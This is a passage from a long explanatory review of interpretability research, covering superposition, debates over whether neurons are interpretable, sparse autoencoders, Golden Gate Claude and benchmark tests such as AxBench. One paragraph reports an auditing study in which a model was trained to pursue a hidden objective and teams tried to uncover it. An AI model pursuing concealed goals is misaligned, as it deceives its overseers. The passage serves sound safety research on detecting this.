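In one experiment, the network had to represent 20 features with five numbers, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five by letting them overlap, beginning with the less important ones. It first put features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, then arranged them in more complicated shapes as they became rarer still. With five rare features and only two numbers, the directions representing them formed a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks that calculated absolute values while the features overlapped.

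These experiments show that networks can use superposition. They are much weaker evidence that a large trained network does, because Elhage and colleagues generated the data and deliberately made the features rare. Nobody has a list of the true features in a real network. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature without committing to any, and acknowledged that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

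Superposition nevertheless became the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons. It also motivated sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate the overlapping features. In April, slides from Stanford (2026) used the toy networks to introduce the idea that a layer can store far more features than it has neurons. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assumed in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that neurons are polysemantic.

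Researchers had reasons to give up on neurons beyond the evidence from one circuit and toy networks. In a 2023 study at Anthropic, a person scored explanations of neurons in a small language model out of 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project the same year, which Cammarata had started, could explain only about 1.7% of a model's neurons even by its most generous measure. These results showed that neurons were hard to explain with the tools of the time, but not that superposition was the reason.

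### A co-discoverer changes position

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the Circuits group had misread its own evidence. No later neuron recovers the car from that combination of dog neurons, so the network wasn't storing the car there. Cammarata now regards the connections as ordinary generalisation. The group published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata has never seen another or heard of anyone publishing one.

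Cammarata also now believes that the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report by MIT Technology Review. This may be right, but it rests on a plausible reading of pictures, as the earlier explanation did. If it is correct, the neuron should also respond to V shapes on other objects.

The evidence from retraining is stronger. Cammarata blames the confusing last layer of InceptionV1 on weak tools and on design problems that made the deeper layers learn badly. Cammarata retrained the network with improvements that later networks use, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions of the network that varied 300-fold in size were also broadly interpretable. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to combine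 unrelated things, the smallest versions should have been the most confusing. Instead, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars.

This is good evidence that an image classifier of this kind doesn't need polysemantic neurons, but it doesn't directly show what happened in the original network, which had a different design. Cammarata retrained the original design and found that the least legible neurons spread into related concepts, rather than arbitrary ones, as they developed. "Easy to interpret" is also a person's judgment, and Zimmermann's tests had shown that people shown the images that most activate a neuron could predict little about its ordinary behaviour.

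### Counting the jobs of a neuron

Cammarata made similar claims about language models. In many of them, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs, and SiLU is a smooth variant of the ReLU. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. One neuron can therefore respond strongly in two opposite directions, which researchers call its poles.

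In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

The estimate depends on what counts as one job. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the Titanic and more weakly on topics such as other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool assigned this neuron several unrelated jobs, but Cammarata found that it often activates when the next word is "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and thinks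 it accounts for most of the remaining confusion.

Such histories are informative when researchers observe them during training. When researchers reconstruct one afterwards, they could connect almost any two things by adding enough intermediate steps. The most convincing check would be to give the same raters random combinations of neurons, which should look much less unified. Cammarata advises against treating the 90% figure as precise and included a number partly because early readers felt lost without one.

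### An essay ahead of its technical paper

The 26,000-word essay was a demonstration as well as an argument, with a page where readers could browse the neurons of the retrained network. It came from Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. By October 16, the Chinese technology site Leiphone had covered it under a headline that translates as "AI is not a black box, 99% of neurons are clearly visible", but Cammarata's figure of 99% to 100% was for one layer of a retrained image classifier.

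Goodfire published the accompanying technical paper on November 10, more than three weeks after the Leiphone article. As with several earlier tools, public excitement therefore preceded most of the measurements. But other researchers published their own experiments on neurons on November 23 and 28, within about six weeks of the article, whereas guided backpropagation had been available for four years before the randomization test.

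Commercial interest may have added to the attention. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. The talks had been going on for months, so the essay may not have prompted them. Goodfire also had no obvious commercial reason to defend neurons. In Sequoia Capital's July 2025 podcast *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, had discussed breakthroughs in resolving superposition with sparse autoencoders.

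### Switching off the weakest neurons

The technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Many layers of this mixture-of-experts model contain separate groups of neurons called experts. A router sends each piece of text to a few of them, and one shared expert processes every piece.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at any moment. For each piece of text, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. So for a given word, a researcher might be able to ignore most of the neurons in the chosen experts.

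This result is weaker evidence about what the remaining neurons mean, because a neuron could activate rarely and strongly and still respond to both cats and cars. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations by the role they play. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some had several, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

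They also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations word by word. Substituting the simulation for the neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.
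- A model used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, the pieces of text a model processes.

The simulation is the most demanding of these tests, because the description has to replace the neuron inside the model. The first test is easier than the 95% figure suggests, because a description such as "Colorado" will distinguish a passage about Denver from random text, even if it can't distinguish that passage from one about Utah.

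In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activated for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel, so it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But in both cases it added the word "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

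They also found that a single fact can depend on many neurons, so changing one neuron usually doesn't make a model get the fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with both simpler methods and ones that need more training. Selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The selected neurons were about as effective as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour. For someone choosing a tool, these comparisons are more useful than an estimate of how many neurons are clean.

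### More models, more neurons

The Goodfire paper's results on switching off neurons all came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model's loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token.

Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed still rose because the larger models have many more of them. The table covers dense models, which have no separate experts.

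| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A researcher who wants to explain one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model would therefore have about 286,000 active neurons to account for, even if each had a clear meaning. Many of them may contribute little to that prediction, and the test doesn't show how few would be enough to explain it. The follow-up also credits research by Transluce, which found in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful.

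Goodfire's own model looked less sparse when inneratom-ai included the shared expert, which the original test had left untouched. Under the original rule for choosing neurons, the model then kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. It needed 12% when inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, which is a more efficient way to choose them.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends one expert mostly numbers, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in numbers. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from grouping the tokens. The researchers hadn't yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

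The follow-up measures how many neurons a model needs, while Cammarata's 90% estimate is about how many have one main function. The follow-up therefore doesn't refute the estimate, despite its title. The researchers plan to study Cammarata's claim separately.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Cammarata's results and those from the toy networks could both be right if superposition occurs in one part of a language model but not another. Linsefors (2026) proposed this in late November in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. A transformer passes information between its layers in a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds its results to. The neurons in this dispute belong to the MLP blocks, which use the stream to calculate new activations. Linsefors expects compression like superposition in the stream, but not among the neurons.

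One reason is that the stream is much more crowded. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), and they all write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions in that stream can be free of overlap. Unless many neurons write nearly the same thing, their outputs must interfere, even if each neuron represents only one feature.

Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more of the network's resources than superposition saved. Another reason is that VPD, a method from Goodfire for breaking a model into components, found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. These arguments are plausible, but they are about what a well-trained network ought to do rather than measurements of what existing networks do. They are also compatible with the 2022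 paper, where Elhage and colleagues pointed out that superposition can occur in representations that aren't made of neurons.

Turner and colleagues studied interference in the residual stream directly by training a one-layer language model and calculating how strongly each component affects the others through the stream. Because the stream is so narrow, two components that never interact on real text can still appear strongly connected. Someone who read the weights like a program might then describe a mechanism that the model never uses. Making each neuron interpretable would therefore not be enough to make the connections between neurons clear.

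A more basic objection is that features may not be directions at all. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that made a language model perform four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each made the model perform one task, but their sum made it perform a third, unrelated one. Neither should happen if a direction always stands for one feature. Hewitt searched for vectors with these effects, so the results don't show that ordinary features behave this way, but they show that the assumption can fail badly in common language models, including in practical attempts to change their behaviour. Hewitt wrote about the assumption partly because interpretability researchers treat it as a "core aesthetic" as well as a hypothesis to test.

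### Objections to the essay

Before the technical paper appeared, MIT Technology Review asked other researchers about Cammarata's essay, and a summary of its article, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), reports their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written for a meeting that Goodfire helped organise, Potts had defended the field against people who dismiss it. The technical paper, which appeared in November, addresses part of his criticism by supporting the case for neurons with measurements that others can repeat.

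Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the research interesting but thought it changed little about the prospects for interpretability. His team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and better neuron labels alone wouldn't show that a full account is now achievable. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's detailed work and "well-designed graphics" but regretted that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the results apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

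Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because a person could know the main function of most neurons and still understand very little of how hundreds of thousands of them produce one answer. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

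## Sparse autoencoders: demonstrations and tests

The superposition hypothesis holds that a neural network stores features as overlapping directions. If so, separating those directions would give researchers units that are easier to interpret than neurons. Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do this. An SAE is a second neural network that represents the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It learns these features without labels.

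Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea behind sparse autoencoders to research on sparse coding in the 1990s. The new developments in 2023 and 2024 were the larger scale and a demonstration chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of numbers that a language model produces at one layer for one token. The SAE's encoder first calculates an activation for every feature i in the dictionary:

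fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction, dᵢ, by its activation and adds up the results with a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts e, b, d and c over billions of tokens to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, a large dictionary could reconstruct x almost perfectly but use so many features at once that nobody could interpret the result.

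Suppose that x has only two numbers and is (3, 4) for some token. The dictionary has three features with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. With c = 0 and λ = 1, some of the ways to describe x are:

| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Charge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| A at 3, B at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
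| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C at 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The last option has the lowest loss. The encoder can produce it if C has the weights (0.6, 0.8) and the constant −0.5, since 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.5 = 4.5. If A has the weights (1, −0.75) and the same constant, its total is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero.

The sparsity penalty makes the SAE understate C slightly. More seriously, it favors one feature over two, regardless of how the language model represents the input. Even if the model kept "red" in A and "square" in B, the SAE would still learn a single feature for red squares. A short description is easier to read, but the loss doesn't measure whether later layers of the model use the same features.

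### From passages to labels

An SAE's features have numbers but no labels. To label a feature, a researcher or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and writes down what they have in common.

The passages that activate a feature most strongly can make it look more specific than it is. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) measured this for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens that activated the feature above a level of 5, but only 25% of those that barely activated it. That 25% is still far above chance, since Arabic script made up 0.13% of all the training tokens, but someone who read only the top passages would never see the 75% of weakly activating tokens that were not Arabic script.

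The label also depends on the reader's choice of words. Twenty passages about the Golden Gate Bridge fit the labels "the Golden Gate Bridge", "San Francisco landmarks" and "suspension bridges" equally well. To choose between them, a researcher has to check whether the feature activates on passages about other bridges and landmarks. The usual labelling procedure starts from what activated the feature and doesn't require this check.

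### Arabic script and a blind rater

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. They published an interactive page where readers could browse every feature, including those nobody had selected as examples.

The researchers described at length features that responded to Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of encoding data as text. They admitted to cherry-picking these features because a short program can recognise such text. For each one, they tested whether the feature affected the model's output as well as whether it correlated with the text. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and holding a feature at a high value made the model write the matching kind of text.

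To test the other features, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The ranges were drawn evenly from weak to strong so that the top passages could not dominate. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A language model that read the explanations was also 74% accurate at predicting which words a feature made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

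This is better evidence than most heatmap papers offered, although the rater was an author and rated few cases. But neurons are an easy baseline to beat, and the result doesn't show whether a simpler way of finding directions would have done as well. The dictionary was also incomplete. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction removed 21% of the layer's benefit to the model.

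"Towards Monosemanticity" included a randomization test, which heatmap users had gone years without. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. It found many features for single words, such as "span" and "file", and others that they could not make sense of. After looking through the features without blind scoring, they concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure. Later researchers who used scores found a much smaller difference between trained and randomized models.

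### Claude and the Golden Gate Bridge

Seven months after the one-layer study, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which about 65% never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

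Templeton and colleagues' most convincing example was a feature for errors in computer code. It activated on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero. When the researchers forced it to a high value, Claude reported an error in code that had none. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the error. Each test ruled out a simpler label, which reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly can't do. The researchers chose their example features because they were easy to interpret, and did not present them as typical.

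The example that people remember, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, came from the largest dictionary. On May 23, 2024, two days after the paper came out, Anthropic put a version of Claude online for 24 hours with this feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and would tell of a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story.

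In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) called the model "absurdly fun and weird" and reported that its first suggestion for naming a pet pelican was "Golden Gate". A week later, the podcast Hard Fork featured the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson in *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024). The episode's description presented the experiment as a major breakthrough in understanding language models.

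The arithmetic behind the demonstration is simple. Forcing a feature from its ordinary value f to a chosen value α adds (α − f) times the feature's direction to the model's activation:

new x = x + (α − f)d

In the paper, the researchers set the bridge feature to ten times the highest value they had observed. If feature C's highest value in the small example were 4.5, setting it to 45 would change (3, 4) to (27.3, 36.4).

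Golden Gate Claude shows that this direction can make the model talk about the bridge, a result that choosing a favorable picture could not have produced. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, because ordinary text never activates the feature that strongly. Anthropic also contrasted the method with prompting and called it a "precise, surgical change", but the model brought the bridge into nearly every answer, so the change was not precise. The demonstration also did not compare Golden Gate Claude with a model simply prompted to mention the bridge.

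### Free dictionaries

SAEs take a lot of computing to train, so most researchers relied on ones that others had released. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Training it took more than a fifth of the computing used for GPT-3. Another group released Llama Scope, with millions of features from Llama-3.1-8B. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone browse the Gemma Scope features with labels written by a language model, much as Anthropic's page had done for the one-layer model.

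Chris Potts, a co-author of AxBench, the best-known test of SAEs, says the effect on the field was large. By his account, people treated interpretability and SAEs as nearly the same thing from May 23, 2024, the day Golden Gate Claude came out, to March 26, 2025. During those months he met junior researchers who thought no other approach was conceivable. In August 2024 he objected publicly that SAEs had no record of empirical success to justify dropping the alternatives.

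Potts believes that the bridge demonstration made the field commit to SAEs. His account deserves some weight because he was there and complained at the time, but he also helped develop rival methods, and he dates the shift from memory rather than from a count of papers. The demonstration and the research paper came out two days apart, so timing cannot show which of them influenced researchers more. Gemma Scope, which followed within months, may also have increased adoption by making SAEs much easier to use.

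The demonstrations can't have started the interest in SAEs, either. Bricken and colleagues mention that other groups, responding to the toy models of superposition, had published interim reports on the method before them. Those groups had a theoretical reason to want such a tool before the pictures appeared.

Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in October 2024, before the tests, that an SAE is in effect a probe without labels. It therefore inherits the old criticisms of probes, including the lack of evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. They noted that checking this for SAE features requires resource-intensive causal experiments.

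### Dictionaries of random networks

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the randomization test on a larger scale in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and had a language model label the features and score the labels. Features from random and trained transformers got similar scores, and the usual measures of SAE quality were also broadly similar. This held across layers and model sizes.

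One likely reason is that text itself has plenty of structure. A random network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, and an SAE can recover a feature for a word such as "span" from those patterns. Such a feature is easy to label and the label predicts its activations well, so it scores highly even though the network has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues had seen these single-word features in their shuffled model, and the two studies differ mainly in how the researchers interpreted them.

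The later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the finding to "many settings" and concludes that a high average score does not by itself show that an SAE has recovered something the model computes. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random baselines and measuring how abstract features are. A feature for code errors across three programming languages would presumably score well on abstractness, and a random network would be very unlikely to have such a feature.

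*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the language model. Its baselines held either the feature directions or the pattern of activations to random values. They did almost as well as fully trained SAEs:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
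| Changing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The same paper includes an experiment on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features because they had made them. Three of four leading types of SAE found only 7% to 9% of these features while still explaining about 71% of the variation. This seriously weakens the usual argument that a good reconstruction means good features. The experiment doesn't show how many true features an SAE finds in a real model, where finding them may be easier or harder.

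If SAEs found a model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When two such SAEs each learned about 131,000 features from one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. Bricken and colleagues had reported that their Arabic feature had a close match in another language model (a correlation of 0.91). Both results can be true if a feature as distinct as Arabic script turns up every time while most others depend on the starting weights, but then the showcased Arabic feature was a poor guide to the rest.

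### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the comparison that Golden Gate Claude had lacked, and used the Golden Gate Bridge to illustrate their procedure. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, so an SAE feature supposedly represented each concept. They tested Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on two tasks.

The first task was to detect a concept in a text. A language model wrote passages that contained the concept, and the test also included difficult passages that used a related word in another sense. Wu and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random passage with the concept above one without it (0.5 for guessing).

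The second task was steering. The model had to answer an ordinary request while working in the concept, and another language model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the request and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 on the three parts give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any part makes the overall score zero. An answer that discussed the bridge fluently but ignored the question would therefore score zero.

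One of the rival methods, difference-in-means, needs no training. It averages the model's activations over texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average over texts that don't, and uses the result as the concept's direction. Another, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed themselves, learns a direction for both tasks at once.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
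| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

For steering, asking the model was more than five times as effective as turning up an SAE feature. The labelled feature also did much worse at detection than a program that counted words. The program may have had an advantage, though, because the language model that wrote the texts tends to repeat itself.

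The last two rows show different faults. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose the feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a feature for the concept was usually there, but the label had led to the wrong one. They acknowledged that poor labels were partly to blame for the SAEs' scores. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, though. Needing labelled texts also removes the main attraction of an SAE, since the same texts are enough to compute a difference of means.

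### Probes and harmful requests

Two other studies in early 2025 tested whether SAEs improve on ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets and chose conditions in which a ready-made dictionary of concepts should help, such as when examples were scarce or mislabelled. Probes built on SAE features outperformed ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

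Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs in March 2025. The researchers wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and new kinds of request. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones.

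The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and it too did worse on new requests. The reconstruction had apparently lost information useful to the probe. This loss is consistent with the missing third of the variation in Claude, and it is a particular worry for safety because an auditor can't inspect what the SAE leaves out. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, the first step in its wider change of strategy.

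Researchers took these results unusually seriously because the team that reported them had built Gemma Scope. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had also co-authored the Kantamneni study. Potts complains that most negative evaluations had little effect until prominent supporters of SAEs began to say similar things.

### Were the baselines fair?

The most direct reply to AxBench came in May 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that the test had used badly labelled features. In place of labels written by a language model, they used tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature got the label "baseball" if it activated often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each of 11 forums and chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

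With these labels, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B scored close to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but still below prompting. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the part of the score that measures only whether the concept appears. This is good evidence that the Neuronpedia labels had lowered the SAEs' scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result is weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA. They took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on their own concepts, and "baseball" is probably easier to work into an answer than many of the labels on Neuronpedia. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, which they thought might be because the labels were simpler. They also picked the best matches, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts. A fair comparison would run every method on the same concepts.

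Jørgensen and Hansen suggested that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because companies train these models to follow prompts. Whether it is unfair depends on what the SAE is for. If the goal is to make a model mention baseball, prompting is a fair baseline because it is the obvious method and the user should choose whichever works best. But prompting can't show whether feature 7,000 represents baseball, while steering is a useful experiment for testing that. Jørgensen and Hansen seem to agree, since they describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it for research rather than products.

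Potts replied with a two-verse rap, insulting SAEs in one verse and his own group's causal methods in the other, and published line-by-line notes on both. He thinks researchers were irrational to rush to SAEs and just as irrational to abandon them, as if carpenters had given up woodwork on learning that a jigsaw is mainly good for curves. He doesn't think interpretability is in worse shape than other parts of AI, where researchers carry on through similar setbacks without declaring a crisis.

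### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Every method that AxBench compares with SAEs requires researchers to specify the concept in advance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other. A probe for harmful requests can't show an auditor that a model has learned some other unwanted behavior. An SAE might, because the auditor can browse its dictionary without already suspecting a particular problem.

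In an exercise published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using SAEs, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The team that failed had access to neither the model's internals nor the training data. This is encouraging for audits that use a model's internals, but the result does not isolate what the SAEs contributed, because the successful teams had several advantages.

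Other defenders have tried to fix the method. The original loss penalizes feature activations, which makes an SAE underestimate them, so a feature that should be at 5 might come out at 4.5. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token. JumpReLU SAEs set every activation below a threshold to zero and leave the others unchanged. These changes improve reconstruction, but AxBench had already tested an improved design, because the Gemma Scope SAEs it used were JumpReLU SAEs. Transcoders, which Anthropic adopted for tracing circuits, go further and imitate what a part of the model computes, while an SAE only describes the model's activations at one point.

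A larger dictionary can split one feature into many. In one of Bricken and colleagues' bigger dictionaries, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Barez and colleagues list splitting among the known failures of SAEs, along with features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change with the initialization.

### Fifteen months

SAEs got a serious outside test sooner after they appeared than the early heatmaps did. The table lists the year each tool appeared and the year of the first well-known test of whether it described the model or beat a simple alternative.

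| Tool | Introduced | Test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heatmaps | 2013 | Shifted inputs, 2017 | About 4 years |
| Guided backpropagation | 2014 | Shifted inputs, 2017; random weights, 2018 | About 3 to 4 years |
| Grad-CAM | 2016 | Random weights, 2018 | About 2 years |
| Integrated gradients | 2017 | Shifted inputs, 2017 | Under a year |
| SAEs for language models | October 2023 | Random transformers and AxBench, January 2025 | 15 months |

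Tests came eight months after Golden Gate Claude. That was sooner than for the early heatmaps, but less of an improvement over later ones such as integrated gradients, which researchers tested within a year. They had a set of tests ready by then, and anyone proposing SAEs in 2023 could have drawn on the same experience. Bricken and colleagues did, with their shuffled model, but Golden Gate Claude was released without a comparable check.

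The delay was partly because Anthropic had released neither Claude nor its SAE, so outsiders could not run experiments on them. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope and let anyone experiment on its SAEs. AxBench followed about five months later. Potts says his group built AxBench in a few months on a very small budget.

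## How methods get chosen and what criticism changed

The Google DeepMind researchers who cut back their work on sparse autoencoders had built the tools they tested, but most users of interpretability methods choose one that somebody else invented. They often use it in a project on another subject, such as a disease, and may never read the papers that criticise it.

### The reasons people give

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 24 of them in universities, who had used post hoc explanation methods. Each person described a recent project and ticked their reasons for choosing its explanation method.

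| Reason | People | Share of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement, or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
| Popular | 16 | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 10 | 29.4% |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 8 | 23.5% |

The counts add up to 52 because people could tick several reasons, so some of the ten who cited rigour may also have cited popularity. With a sample this small, the gap between 18 and 10 could easily shrink in a repeat survey.

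Respondents could choose only from these four reasons, and none was that a good picture had persuaded them. The closest was a user-friendly interface, which concerns the people who receive the explanations. The survey is therefore not evidence against the influence of pictures.

Choosing a method by its popularity may have been a sensible shortcut. Of the 34 respondents, 24 had used attribution methods, and between them they named 16 different ones. Eight people said they hadn't known which method to choose. Nine further respondents had used only models simple enough to read directly, and rigour was a more common reason among them, cited by six.

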